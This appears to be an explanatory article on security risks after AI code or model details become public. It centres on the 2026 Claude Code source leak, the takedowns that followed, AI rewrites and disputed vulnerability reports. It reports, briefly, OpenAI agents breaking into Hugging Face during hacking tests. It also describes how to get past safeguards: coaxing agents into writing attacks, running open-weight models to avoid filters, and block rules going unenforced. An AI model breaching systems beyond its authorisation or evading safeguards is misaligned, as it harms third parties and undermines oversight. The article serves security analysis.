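# Security risks after AI source code or model details become public

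## What parts of an AI system can become public?

Companies that develop AI systems keep much of what they build private, including the program code, the trained model and the instructions the model receives before a customer types anything. Sometimes this material gets out by mistake or theft. For example, the source code of Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, became public in March 2026. Other developers publish whole models on purpose. Once people outside the company have copies, nobody can take them back.

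The security risk depends heavily on which part became public. A news story about an "AI leak" may be about a page of instructions, a large body of ordinary software or the model itself. These differ in how useful they are to an attacker and in whether the developer can replace them.

### One request through a product

An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing files, as well as answering in text. When a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a login page fails and fix it, the request passes through the agent harness before it reaches the model. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, context and permissions. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* uses the term for Claude Code itself, the program people install, which is separate from the Claude model.

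A harness works in a loop. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a paper on AI agents, breaks one version into six phases. The harness loads the system prompt and the list of available tools. It assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will see on this turn, and sends it to the model. It then checks whether the reply contains a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as opening a file. If it is a request, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the context. Finally, it checks whether the context has passed a set length and needs compressing, then starts the next round. Repairing the login page might take dozens of rounds.

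The system prompt consists of instructions the developer gives the model before the user's input. *Agents' Last Exam* describes a harness whose system prompt combines a persona, memory from earlier sessions, usage notes for each tool, facts about the machine, rules of behaviour and special skills. Some of this text usually comes from configuration files, which customers often write for their own projects, so a leaked prompt can expose the customer as well as the developer.

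An AI system has safeguards at several points. The provider can filter the incoming text and the model's output, and training teaches the model to refuse some requests. The harness adds its own controls. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, distinguish two of them. A sandbox enforces a hard limit on which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. Permission rules determine which actions the agent may take within that limit without asking; Claude Code, for example, has allow, ask and deny rules. Either control can fail while the other still works. An agent in an intact sandbox can still delete the project it is working on, and a cautious approval rule doesn't help once a process has escaped the sandbox. Gertler and colleagues also point out that written instructions guide the model but enforce nothing by themselves. A reader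 of a leaked system prompt can therefore see what the developer wanted, but needs the code to see what the software will block.

In most commercial products, the model runs on the provider's computers, while a coding agent's harness usually runs on the customer's. The developer can therefore sell the product without releasing the model, but has to give the harness in some form to everyone who installs it.

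An AI system's activity leaves logs of prompts, replies and tool calls. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists what an investigator would want to collect after an incident. Most of the items on that list could also leak, but the model's intermediate calculations and the fully assembled context are unlikely to, because they exist only briefly and systems rarely save them.

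### What lies behind the product

The model itself has an architecture and weights. The architecture is the model's design, meaning its layers, their sizes and how they connect. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them and compatible software can run the model. Most of the money spent on training goes into producing the weights, but copying the finished files costs almost nothing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the training of Meta's Llama 2 models at 3.3 million hours of processor time, or about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices.

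Training code, which turns data into weights, can also become public. So can algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished training or design methods that give better results for the same computing power. These secrets may be contained in the training code, written in a document or known to an engineer. Credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) are not specific to AI. They appear in code, logs and even screenshots, so a leak of otherwise unimportant material can expose them.

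The available measurements suggest that the harness matters to an AI system's performance. Gertler and colleagues cite a test on 50 software tasks in which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 2% (one task) in one harness and 12% (six tasks) in another. The sixfold ratio is weak evidence because so few tasks were solved and the comparison did not equalise computing effort. An older comparison also found a gap. On the hard tasks of a test called CORE-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 21.5% in a purpose-built harness and 6.7% in a general one.

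A developer may be able to replace a part of an AI system without disabling the copies already in circulation. Credentials are the easiest part to disable, since revoking a key makes every copy of it useless. Weights are at the other extreme, because the old model keeps working for anyone who has it, even if the developer trains a better one.

| Part | What a copy reveals | Can the developer replace it? |
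|---|---|---|
| Agent harness | How the product builds context, runs tools and checks permissions, with any flaws in that code | Yes, by an update and without retraining; old copies still show the general design |
| System prompt | What the developer tells the model to do and avoid | Yes, quickly |
| Filters | What the safeguards look for, and what they miss | Partly; rules change quickly, trained filters more slowly |
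| Logs | What users asked and what the agent did | No |
| Architecture | The model's size and design | Only with a new model |
| Weights | The working model | Only with a new model; old copies keep running |
| Training code | How the developer made the model | For future models only |
| Algorithmic secrets | Methods that save computing power | No; the developer can only find better ones |
| Credentials | Entry to whatever systems they open | Yes; revoked keys are worthless |

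### Black-box access, white-box access and the middle

Security researchers classify outsiders by how much of a system they can access. Someone with black-box access, such as an ordinary customer, can only send inputs and see outputs. Someone with white-box access can inspect the weights and code and run computations with them.

The difference comes mostly from what someone can compute with the weights. They can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output, and they can train the model further. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that such methods find failures more reliably and with less effort than trial and error from outside. They add that someone who can only query a system can't study its components separately. If a product declines a request, for instance, the user may be unable to tell whether a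 filter or the model itself was responsible.

Writers disagree about what counts as grey-box, or intermediate, access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the term for a firm that has the prompts, logs and tool records of a deployed system but not the weights. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines it by what an attacker knows. Its definition includes an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, and one who knows both but not the training data.

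A leaked harness is hard to classify in these terms. Dehghantanha and Homayoun would presumably call it grey-box material, while Casper and colleagues use a separate term, outside-the-box access, for source code, documentation and training details. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats white-box access as including grey-box, and grey-box as including black-box, but keeps outside-the-box access separate. Charnock and colleagues similarly distinguish access to a model from information about it. This separation seems more useful for leaks, because a stranger who reads leaked harness code may learn a great deal about the product but still can do no more with the model than any customer can.

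### Five routes to exposure

Material can become public by accident, without an attacker. In one unusual recent case, programmers asked coding agents to attach before-and-after screenshots to software changes awaiting review on GitHub, a site where companies and individuals keep code in project folders called repositories. GitHub accepted such images through a web browser, but the agents worked from a text command line. Some of them instead posted the screenshots in a public repository, where anyone, including the reviewers, could see them.

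*PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow in September 2026, reported more than 13,000 exposed internal images from over 300 organisations, including a frontier AI lab. In 93% of cases the images were under an employee's own username, so a company auditing its official GitHub account would miss them. Glow's examples are billing records, a treasury console and unreleased product features. None shows the inside of a model, so the case is better evidence of how internal material can become public than of how much harm exposed model details could do. Glow advised companies to remove the images everywhere, to ask anyone with a copy to do the same, and to change any secrets legible in them, which is the only step that doesn't need anyone else's cooperation.

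Material can also leak through authorised recipients. Developers give outside evaluators access so that they can test models for dangerous abilities, and Charnock and colleagues consider a leak from these evaluators unlikely but possible. They add that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Restrictions on recipients are also hard to enforce. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA 1, an early 2023 model whose weights spread beyond the users Meta had approved.

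Most people picture parts of an AI system becoming public through an intrusion. In July 2026, during tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. They downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which drew on a technical report OpenAI released in August. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, when the company was still assessing the damage, lists internal datasets and several credentials but does not mention repositories. Hugging Face had by then revoked and replaced the affected credentials, but there is no equivalent step for copied code. Theft differs from publication in that the copy may stay with a single party.

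An outsider can also infer details of a system from its public interface, without obtaining any files. NIST calls this kind of attack model extraction. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from the word probabilities that some interfaces return. The model computes those probabilities from a shorter internal list of numbers, and an outsider who collects enough of the probabilities can work out the length of that list. This method reveals facts about the architecture but does not come close to producing a working copy of the weights.

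Finally, a developer may release material deliberately. Usually this is an open-weight model, meaning that the developer publishes the weights but often not the training code or data. Kapoor and colleagues stress that release is irreversible and that, by default, the developer does not see what people do with the model afterwards. In July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with commercial hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the attack records it submitted, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. An attacker could also avoid providers' safeguards this way.

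### Marginal risk

In the debate over deliberate release, Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk of misuse that open models add beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search. The same measure can be applied to a leak by asking what someone can do now that they could not do before.

Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing whether releasing a model increases risk. An analyst names the threat and the people likely to pursue it, describes how large the risk already is, and sets out the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that the release increases the risk, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states what remains uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. The gaps did not make the studies wrong, but on their own the studies could not show that open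 models had increased the danger.

The method gives different results for different kinds of misuse. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had tools for this. They found that open models considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could tailor an image model to a particular person and the defences looked weak. The judgement on software flaws reflects the models of early 2024. Kapoor and colleagues expected such judgements to change as models improved, and by July 2026 Hugging Face was dealing with AI agents that could break into live systems.

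The method does not weigh the benefits of openness against the added risk, and it cannot count dangers that nobody has thought of. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with what was already available. It adds that a comparison made on the day of release does not rule out later harm, since other people can modify the model afterward.

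The baseline for a leaked harness is what outsiders could already do: use the product, read its documentation, and study open-source harnesses such as OpenHands or SWE-agent. The leak adds the details specific to that product, including its flaws. The baseline for leaked weights is the best open-weight model available, since people could also run that model without a provider's filters. Outsiders can't make this comparison for the four Hugging Face repositories because Axios reports how many there were but not what they contained.

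## Why can a leaked copy not be taken back?

A developer can delete its own copy of a leaked file and ask other people to delete theirs, but it can't find out who has one. Within hours of the Claude Code leak, Anthropic could no longer find out who had a copy.

### How the code got out

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which programmers download software. Its engineers write the program in TypeScript, with readable names and comments, but customers are meant to get a minified version. A tool makes this version by joining the files, removing the comments and shortening the names, so that a function called "checkPermission" might become "q". When minified code crashes, the error message gives a position in the compressed text, which is of little help to an engineer. A source map is a debugging file, needed by engineers but not by customers, that translates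 such positions back to the right file and line of the original.

Version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, released on 31 March 2026, included a 59.8 MB source map. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File*, the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that anyone could download. The archive held the original TypeScript, which VentureBeat puts at 512,000 lines in 1,906 files. InfoQ traces the mistake to Bun, the software Claude Code runs on, which produces source maps by default. Adding one line to the package's list of excluded files would have kept the map out of the release.

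Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, announced the find on X at about 4:23 UTC on 31 March, and within hours other people had put the code on GitHub. *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March, perhaps because it was still the evening of the 30th in California.

Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day. It told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, that the release had contained "some internal source code" but no sensitive customer data or credentials, and blamed human error in packaging, "not a security breach". Nolan adds that the leak did not include the Claude model's weights. It exposed the agent harness, the instructions the harness gives the model, and dozens of features that Anthropic had built but not released. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* also mentions internal data on model performance.

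The leaked source code is much easier to understand than the minified program every customer already had, because it includes the names, comments and file structure for half a million lines of code. InfoQ calls the difference qualitative. Customers' existing access does reduce the marginal risk, and some programmers thought the fuss overdone. One commenter whom InfoQ quotes pointed out that the minified program already contained the prompts as plain text.

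In February 2025, Nolan reports, an early version of Claude Code had already exposed its original code in a similar way, including how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic removed that version and took the public code down. Axios counts the 2026 leak as the second in just over a year, while InfoQ cites reports that it was the third.

### The takedown

Anthropic turned to copyright law. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, a website is not liable for infringing material that its users post, as long as it follows the law's rules for takedown notices. According to GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, a copyright owner sends a notice identifying the material, under penalty of perjury. GitHub checks that the notice is complete but leaves the two sides to settle whether the claim is valid. If the owner claims that an entire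 repository infringes, GitHub disables it without first giving the user the usual business day to make changes. The user can send a counter notice, and GitHub then restores the material unless the copyright owner goes to court within 10 to 14 days.

Forks, which are copies of a repository that their new owners can change independently, complicate the procedure. GitHub records which repositories descend from which, and it used to disable a repository's whole family automatically when it disabled that repository. It ended this with *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), because a fork may differ greatly from its parent, and began requiring copyright owners to name each fork they objected to. As an exception, GitHub may disable an entire family of more than 100 repositories if the copyright owner swears that, judging from a representative number of forks, all or most of the forks infringe as much as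 the parent does.

Anthropic had used this exception before. In March 2025, a month after the first exposure, it swore such a statement about copies of Claude Code, and GitHub processed the notice against a network of 438 repositories (GitHub, 2025). GitHub applied a second notice from Anthropic to 15 more (GitHub, 2025).

In 2026 the same approach also took down legitimate repositories. GitHub reported processing a notice against an "entire network of 8.1K repositories", according to a PCMag story carried in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. Anthropic told VentureBeat that it had named one repository and its forks, but that repository was in the same network as Anthropic's own public Claude Code repository, which thousands of people had legitimately forked. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that one of them, a developer known as Theo, had no leaked code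 in his fork, only a small edit he was proposing. Within hours Anthropic reduced the notice to one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the rest.

Much of the coverage misread the larger number. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, by the legal blogger Jenkins (2026), mistakes GitHub's count of repositories for a count of notices. *Anthropic Races to Contain Leak of Code Behind Claude AI Agent* (Schechner, 2026) reported the removal of more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations" of the code, but most of the repositories turned out to be neither. The 97 that remained are a better guide to how many direct copies that family contained, though people had probably also uploaded the code to repositories outside it. Estimates of the total differ widely. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, on wshoffner.dev, gives 41,500 forks, and another blog,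 Live in the Future, gives 82,000, both of which are hard to reconcile with GitHub's own figure.

### What a takedown cannot reach

Anyone who downloaded the archive before Anthropic removed it may still have it on a laptop or a backup drive. A takedown notice can't remove those copies, because it goes to a host and must include the material's location. Copies on other hosts are visible but may be just as hard to remove. Some people archived the code on decentralised platforms, where no single company can delete a file, and VentureBeat describes mirrors whose operators promised never to take them down.

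A much smaller leak this year shows how quickly a stray copy can appear. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studies software package names that language models invent. These names are sensitive because an attacker could register one and wait for someone to install it. On 30 April, the research team mistakenly put its full list in a public GitHub repository. The team noticed on 23 July, and three days later, before the team had removed anything, a stranger forked the repository. In November, the team erased the list from the repository's entire history and asked GitHub to clear its stored copies, but the fork still contains it. The team now treats the list as having been public since 30 April.

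A hypothetical calculation shows why cooperation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that N people hold a copy and each, independently of the others, deletes it with probability 0.99. That is a very obliging group. The chance that every copy disappears is 0.99 multiplied by itself N times:

P(no copy left) = 0.99^N

If each holder of a leaked copy independently has a 99% chance of deleting it, the chance that every copy is deleted is about 37% with 100 holders and about 0.004% with 1,000. On average, one copy survives in the first case and ten in the second. For even a 50% chance of eliminating all 1,000 copies, each holder would need about a 99.93% chance of complying.

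People who hold copies don't act independently. GitHub can remove thousands of copies with one decision, so the odds of removing every copy from a single site are better than the formula suggests. But some holders have no intention of deleting anything. If one person's probability of deleting their copy is zero, the probability that every copy is deleted is also zero, and that person can supply everyone else again. The same arithmetic applies to any file, including the LLaMA 1 weights.

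Programmers also published rewrites that did what the leaked code did. On the night of the leak, the Korean developer Sigrid Jin used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python. Jin called the result claw-code and put it on GitHub, where it reportedly received 100,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, in a day. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, found that Anthropic's takedowns reached direct copies but not the AI rewrites, and called exposure on this scale "effectively irreversible". According to Jenkins, claw-code was still online at the end of April.

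### Does Anthropic own code that Claude wrote?

A takedown notice depends on a valid copyright. US copyright protects work by human authors, and by several accounts Claude wrote about 90% of Claude Code. *Vibe Coding* quotes the tool's creator as saying of his own code, "I haven't edited a single line since November".

*When Proprietary Code Escapes*, by the law firm Venable, takes the strict view that copyright does not protect source code that an AI system largely produced, though it may protect what people added by selecting, arranging or editing. The main authority is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a federal appeals court refused copyright for a picture whose owner had named an AI system as its only author. In March 2026, the month of the leak, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

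However, *Thaler* may not settle much about Claude Code. The legal writer Evren points out that the case concerned visual art and that Thaler claimed no human contribution. When Evren wrote, no court had applied the rule to the output of a coding tool. The US Copyright Office looks for real creative decisions by a person and has declined to set a percentage. Anthropic's engineers presumably made many such decisions, for example about how to divide up the program or which of Claude's attempts to reject. An analysis on Mondaq concludes that 90% AI-generated code "does not mean 0% copyright", but may mean narrower protection.

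I would expect that argument to carry some weight for a wholesale copy, which reproduces the structure along with everything else.

### Is an AI rewrite a copy?

Copyright protects the way a program is written more than what it does, so a company can legally build a program that behaves like a competitor's. The traditional precaution is a clean room, in which one team studies the original and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original's code builds from the specification alone. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a US court found that a rewrite made this way did not infringe. The court compared the two programs only after setting aside the parts that efficiency or outside constraints required.

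A coding agent removes the separation between the two clean-room teams, since the program that writes the new code can also read the old. Programmers were already arguing about this when Claude Code leaked. Earlier in March, the maintainer of chardet, a widely used library that detects how a text file encodes its characters, had released a version that an AI agent had rewritten, and had put it under a more permissive licence. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the library's original author, Mark Pilgrim, objected that the maintainer's "ample exposure" to the old code over a decade ruled out any claim to a clean room. The maintainer replied that JPlag, a plagiarism detector, had found at most 1.29% similarity between the two versions.

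Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026), in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, tested whether a low similarity score shows that code was written independently. They gave coding agents the full source of an open-source project, asked for a rewrite and let the agents repair it, without human edits, until it passed a fixed set of tests. When they asked for a complete redesign, 42 of 54 rewrites scored below 25% similarity on JPlag, and six scored below 5%, although the agents had access to the original throughout. A low score therefore can't show that a rewrite was made without consulting the original. Scores also varied between identical runs. In 7 of 18 combinations of project and agent, three such runs produced scores both above and below 25%.

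The first draft of a rewrite took a median of 18 minutes for a project of about 5,800 lines. That project is roughly a ninetieth the size of Claude Code, so the figure is weak evidence of how long a full rewrite of Claude Code would take. Jin rewrote only the core.

Anthropic might struggle to prove that a given program descends from its code. In *Launder-Bench*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) had an agent describe what each program did, then rebuild it from the description without seeing the source. They then tested whether detection tools could tell these rewrites from programs that other people had written independently for similar purposes. The best tool that could handle the full set scored 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given 20 candidates, it ranked the true source first 22% of the time. The true source both ranked first and resembled the rewrite more closely than independent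 programs resemble each other in only 1% of cases.

So neither side in such a dispute can rely on comparing the code. This matters less for claw-code, because nobody denies its connection to the leak. Jenkins reports that the project's notice describes the leak as part of its background, while its makers say that audits found no Anthropic source code in it. Such audits can rule out pasted files, but they can't settle the legal question of whether a translation into another programming language copied creative choices that belong to Anthropic.

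Jenkins sees arguments on both sides and finds neither decisive. In Jin's favour, US courts have allowed some copying so that products could work together, and in *Google v. Oracle* the Supreme Court let Google reuse part of the Java programming interface so that developers could apply their skills on a new platform. However, claw-code does much the same job as Claude Code and could take subscribers from it, which counts against Jin. Jenkins thinks claw-code is probably a derivative work, meaning an adaptation that needs the owner's permission, but stresses that no court has tested this.

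### Trade secrets after publication

A company that can't rely on copyright might turn to trade secret law, which doesn't require a human author. Venable explains that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because it is not generally known.

The leak puts both conditions in doubt. The half a million lines of code look generally known, since thousands of people have read them, and Venable warns that wide disclosure can end the protection entirely. An opponent would also question whether Anthropic's measures were reasonable if a similar mistake had happened in 2025. Anthropic could reply that it intended to ship only minified code, that one packaging error doesn't amount to carelessness, and that it acted within a day. This reply seems stronger on reasonable measures than on secrecy,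 since good precautions don't make public information secret again.

Much of Anthropic's confidential information, including its model weights and training methods, was not in the archive, so the leak does not affect those trade secrets. *Vibe Coding* likewise concludes that trade secrecy still works only for code that nobody has exposed.

Leaked code that was mostly machine-written could end up with little protection from either copyright or trade secrecy, because copyright requires a human author and trade secrecy may not survive publication. If Codex wrote most of claw-code, Jin may likewise have no copyright in the rewrite, and anyone could copy it freely.

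### Do takedowns still help?

Takedown notices can still help. Venable advises companies not to "confuse takedown with recovery", but recommends sending notices to slow the spread and preserve legal claims. Tech Policy Press describes Anthropic's aim as getting the code offline or at least restricting its circulation somewhat.

Removing the obvious copies of a leak probably reduces the number of people who read it, because most people who are mildly curious will look on GitHub and stop there. It does much less to stop someone with a reason to keep looking. Disabling thousands of repositories that contained no leaked code may also have cancelled part of the benefit, because the publicity made more people aware of the leak.

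The case for deterrence seems better to me. Schechner reported that the takedown was meant to keep competitors from cloning the tool's features. An established company has a lot to lose from putting code that looks stolen in a product. Evren notes that buyers of software firms now routinely scan the code for material under other people's licences before closing a deal, and a direct copy of Claude Code would be easy to recognise. A lawsuit would also give Anthropic access to emails and agent logs, which could show where a program came from even if the code itself no longer did.

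The claw-code case partly supports this view. Jenkins describes the rewrite as the developers' response to the legal action they expected from Anthropic, so the threat did change what people were willing to publish. But the rewrite was harder to remove and more popular than the copies. The threat also didn't deter xAI, a direct competitor of Anthropic, which Jin says donated credit for its Grok models that "greatly helped" with the work.

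This kind of deterrence protects Anthropic's business more than its users' security. A company that uses leaked code has to keep it in a product, where someone may eventually find it. But a person looking for flaws needs to read the code only once, in private, and copyright is unlikely to deter a criminal who plans to break into computers.

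## How did researchers and criminals use the leaked Claude Code source?

Security companies began reading the leaked code within hours, and one reported a flaw to Anthropic the same day. Criminals acted about as quickly, offering people a copy of the leaked source and giving them malware, a scam that required no knowledge of the code.

### Phoenix Security's AI-assisted review

*Claude Code Critical vulnerability* describes a review by Phoenix Security, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing software flaws. The company started the review on the evening of 31 March and used AI systems for much of the work. Its own tool, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, helped produce more than 100 hypotheses about where an attacker might get the program to do something it shouldn't. The team narrowed these to eight plausible flaws. It then had OpenAI's Codex write test attacks, used Claude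 Opus 4.6 to check the assumptions behind them, and reported three flaws as confirmed.

At most 3% of the original ideas survived. Phoenix says some of the generated material was valid in principle but did not fit how the program is built. It also says the AI agents needed "a bit of persuasion" before they would write attacks.

Phoenix sent Anthropic its first report at 21:13 UTC on 31 March, the day of the leak. Anthropic replied within eight hours that the behaviour was intended, and compared it to a feature of git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Phoenix sent more evidence, but on 3 April Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", saying that the program was working as designed. It closed a second report under the same label, arguing that an attacker would need enough control over the victim's system to be able to run code there already, so "no security boundary is crossed".

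Much of the disagreement is about who should check a project before Claude Code starts work on it. Programmers can run Claude Code unattended, for example in an automated system that reviews every proposed change to a project. Anthropic holds that whoever sets up such a system has vouched for the files in it. Phoenix replies that these systems fetch whatever the project contains, including files a stranger has just submitted, and that Claude Code gives the operator no good way to verify them. Phoenix also thinks the comparison with git weakens Anthropic's case. By its count, the git feature has led to seven catalogued vulnerabilities since 2020, and git's developers have added protections that Claude Code lacks.

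### What became of the three CVE entries

On 6 April, VulnCheck, a security company authorised to issue CVE numbers, published the flaws in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities. They are listed as CVE-2026-35020, CVE-2026-35021 and CVE-2026-35022, with severity scores of 8.6, 8.4 and 9.3 out of 10.

The entries did not last. At the end of April, NVD's *CVE-2026-35021*, a page in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, carried the label "Disputed". On 29 May VulnCheck rejected all three, for a different reason in each case:

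- For the first, MITRE's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) gives the reason that an attacker would already need access equivalent to running code, which is outside what a command-line tool can be expected to defend against.
- For the second, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-35021* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, normal use of Claude Code cannot trigger the code in question.
- For the third, MITRE's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026) points to Claude Code's built-in help text, which describes the behaviour and warns people to use unattended mode only in directories they trust.

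Two of these reasons concern responsibility. Phoenix did run its commands, and it reproduced the behaviour behind CVE-2026-35022 in version 2.1.91, the latest release on 3 April. VulnCheck eventually agreed with Anthropic that Claude Code was not responsible for preventing this. A company that ignores the warning and lets Claude Code run unattended on strangers' contributions could still be harmed, so Phoenix's advice to take settings only from a trusted source remains sensible.

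CVE-2026-35021 failed on the question of whether anything ever reaches the code it describes. Phoenix had isolated that code and run it in a test rig, which can show that the code would misbehave if something reached it, but not that anything does. People who audit from source code often run into this problem because the source includes code that ordinary use never reaches.

Some databases have been slow to update their entries. In July, OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, still listed *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) as disputed. INCIBE shows the rejection together with the old "high" rating. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-35021* (2026) includes the rejection notice but still recommends "Immediate Patch" a few lines below. A company that checks its software against one of these databases could therefore still get a warning based on an entry that the issuing authority has withdrawn.

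### The flaw that Anthropic fixed

A second company, Adversa AI, had more success. On 2 April, it disclosed in *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026) that Claude Code could fail to enforce rules users had set to block particular commands.

Two days later, Adversa AI added a note that Anthropic had apparently fixed the problem in version 2.1.90. The fix must have been out by 3 April, because Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* describes testing version 2.1.91 that day. Adversa's original advice assumed that no fix existed, so for a short period attackers may have been able to read about the flaw while customers could do little about it.

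One reason for the speed may be that Anthropic had already written the fix. Notebookcheck's *Claude Code leak* reports that the leaked version, 2.1.88, contained a newer component that enforced the rules correctly, but that Anthropic had not switched it on in the public product, which still used the older one.

The flaw was real, but Adversa may have overstated it by calling it "critical" in its headline, since the post itself rated the severity as "High". In Adversa's demonstration, a person still had to approve the command, although Adversa points out that nobody is there to refuse when the program runs unattended. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* reports that the Claude model also refused to run some obviously malicious commands during Adversa's tests. Adversa warned that better-disguised instructions might get past the model.

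Most of what outsiders know about the use of the leaked code comes from companies with something to sell. Phoenix's report ends with an invitation to book a demonstration. Adversa, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses, argues in its post that such testing is "not optional" for AI agents. These commercial interests are a reason to discount the companies' strong language more than their facts. Anthropic's release notes support Adversa's finding, and the three CVE records show the results of someone else's review of Phoenix's claims.

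### Would anyone have found these flaws without the leak?

Before the leak, every customer had a minified copy of Claude Code, and people had been taking it apart for a year to work out how it was built. Axios noted on the day of the leak that outside developers had already reverse-engineered the program.

Security researchers had done the same. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate found CVE-2025-54794 and CVE-2025-54795 while Claude Code was still a research preview. The first let the program read files outside its permitted folder, and the second let an attacker run commands without the user's approval. Beber used an automated tool to make the minified code readable, then asked Claude to explain it. He looked for the first flaw because he had found the same mistake in another Anthropic product, a clue that didn't require Claude Code's source.

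*An Evening with Claude (Code)* (Chester, 2025) describes a similar search in more detail. Adam Chester, of the security company SpecterOps, wanted to show a client the risks of connecting Claude Code to outside services. He started from a blog post about the source map that Anthropic had exposed in early 2025, but by October the program had changed so much that he had to begin again with the current minified version. He found a flaw, later assigned the number CVE-2025-64755, in one evening. Anthropic released a fix on 31 October, a week after he first contacted the company.

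At least three more flaws became public in the two months before the leak. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), dated 6 February, describes how Claude Code failed to strictly enforce users' block rules. Adversa later reported a different flaw with a similar effect. On 25 February, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, described CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852. When programmers opened an untrusted project, these flaws could let an attacker run commands on their computers and steal the keys they used to access Anthropic's paid service.

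| Made public | Flaw | Reported by | Had the 2026 source? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | CVE-2025-54794 and CVE-2025-54795 | Cymulate | No | Fixed |
| November 2025 | CVE-2025-64755 | Chester | No | Fixed in 2.0.31 |
| 6 February 2026 | CVE-2026-25724 | GitLab | No | Fixed |
| 25 February 2026 | CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852 | Donenfeld and Vanunu | No | Disclosed after work with Anthropic |
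| 2 April 2026 | Block rules could go unenforced | Adversa AI | Yes | Apparently fixed in 2.1.90 |
| 6 April 2026 | CVE-2026-35020, 35021 and 35022 | Phoenix Security | Yes | Entries rejected on 29 May |

Researchers without the 2026 source had six flaws accepted into the catalogue. The two best-known reviews that used it led to one fix and three rejected entries. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the earlier researchers had a year and the later ones had a few days. Still, the earlier findings show that researchers didn't need the source to find serious flaws in Claude Code.

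The source probably did save time. Chester writes that because the code was minified, he couldn't go through the program methodically, so he searched for promising fragments and renamed functions himself to make sense of them. He also spent several hours trying commands before he understood which checks they were failing. Someone with the original TypeScript would have had the real names and the engineers' comments from the start. For the flaw that Adversa found, a comment stated the assumption that turned out to be wrong, and an internal ticket gave the engineers' reason for it.

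The time a leak saves matters most when skilled people are scarce, and AI tools are making that skill less scarce. *Reverse-engineering Claude's CLI with Kimi K3 and Ghidra* (Bustamante, 2026) reports that in July an AI agent, working without leaked source, took about an hour to recover and review readable code from Claude Code version 2.1.214. The agent found only flaws that it rated medium or low severity.

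It is harder to show that the leak exposed anything that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Phoenix lists version 2.1.87, the release before the leaked one, as affected by its findings, so customers already had software that behaved this way. The flaw Adversa found was also in the public product. In the demonstration, the program displayed a message that it had not fully checked the command, which an attentive user could have noticed without seeing the source code.

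Features that Anthropic had built but not released are a better place to look for hidden flaws, because someone reading the source could find a mistake before it reached the product. Zscaler, a security company, counts 44 switches for optional features in the leaked code, more than 20 of them for features that customers did not yet have. None of the flaws in the table is in an unreleased feature.

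The timing of the reports also doesn't show how much the source helped. The leak gave researchers readable code, but on the same day it also drew attention to Claude Code, giving them a reason to examine it and an audience for their findings. Some of the April findings may have resulted more from that attention than from the code. To separate the two effects, someone would have to give comparable teams the same version of the program, provide the source to only some of them, and compare their times.

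### Has anyone attacked Claude Code with it?

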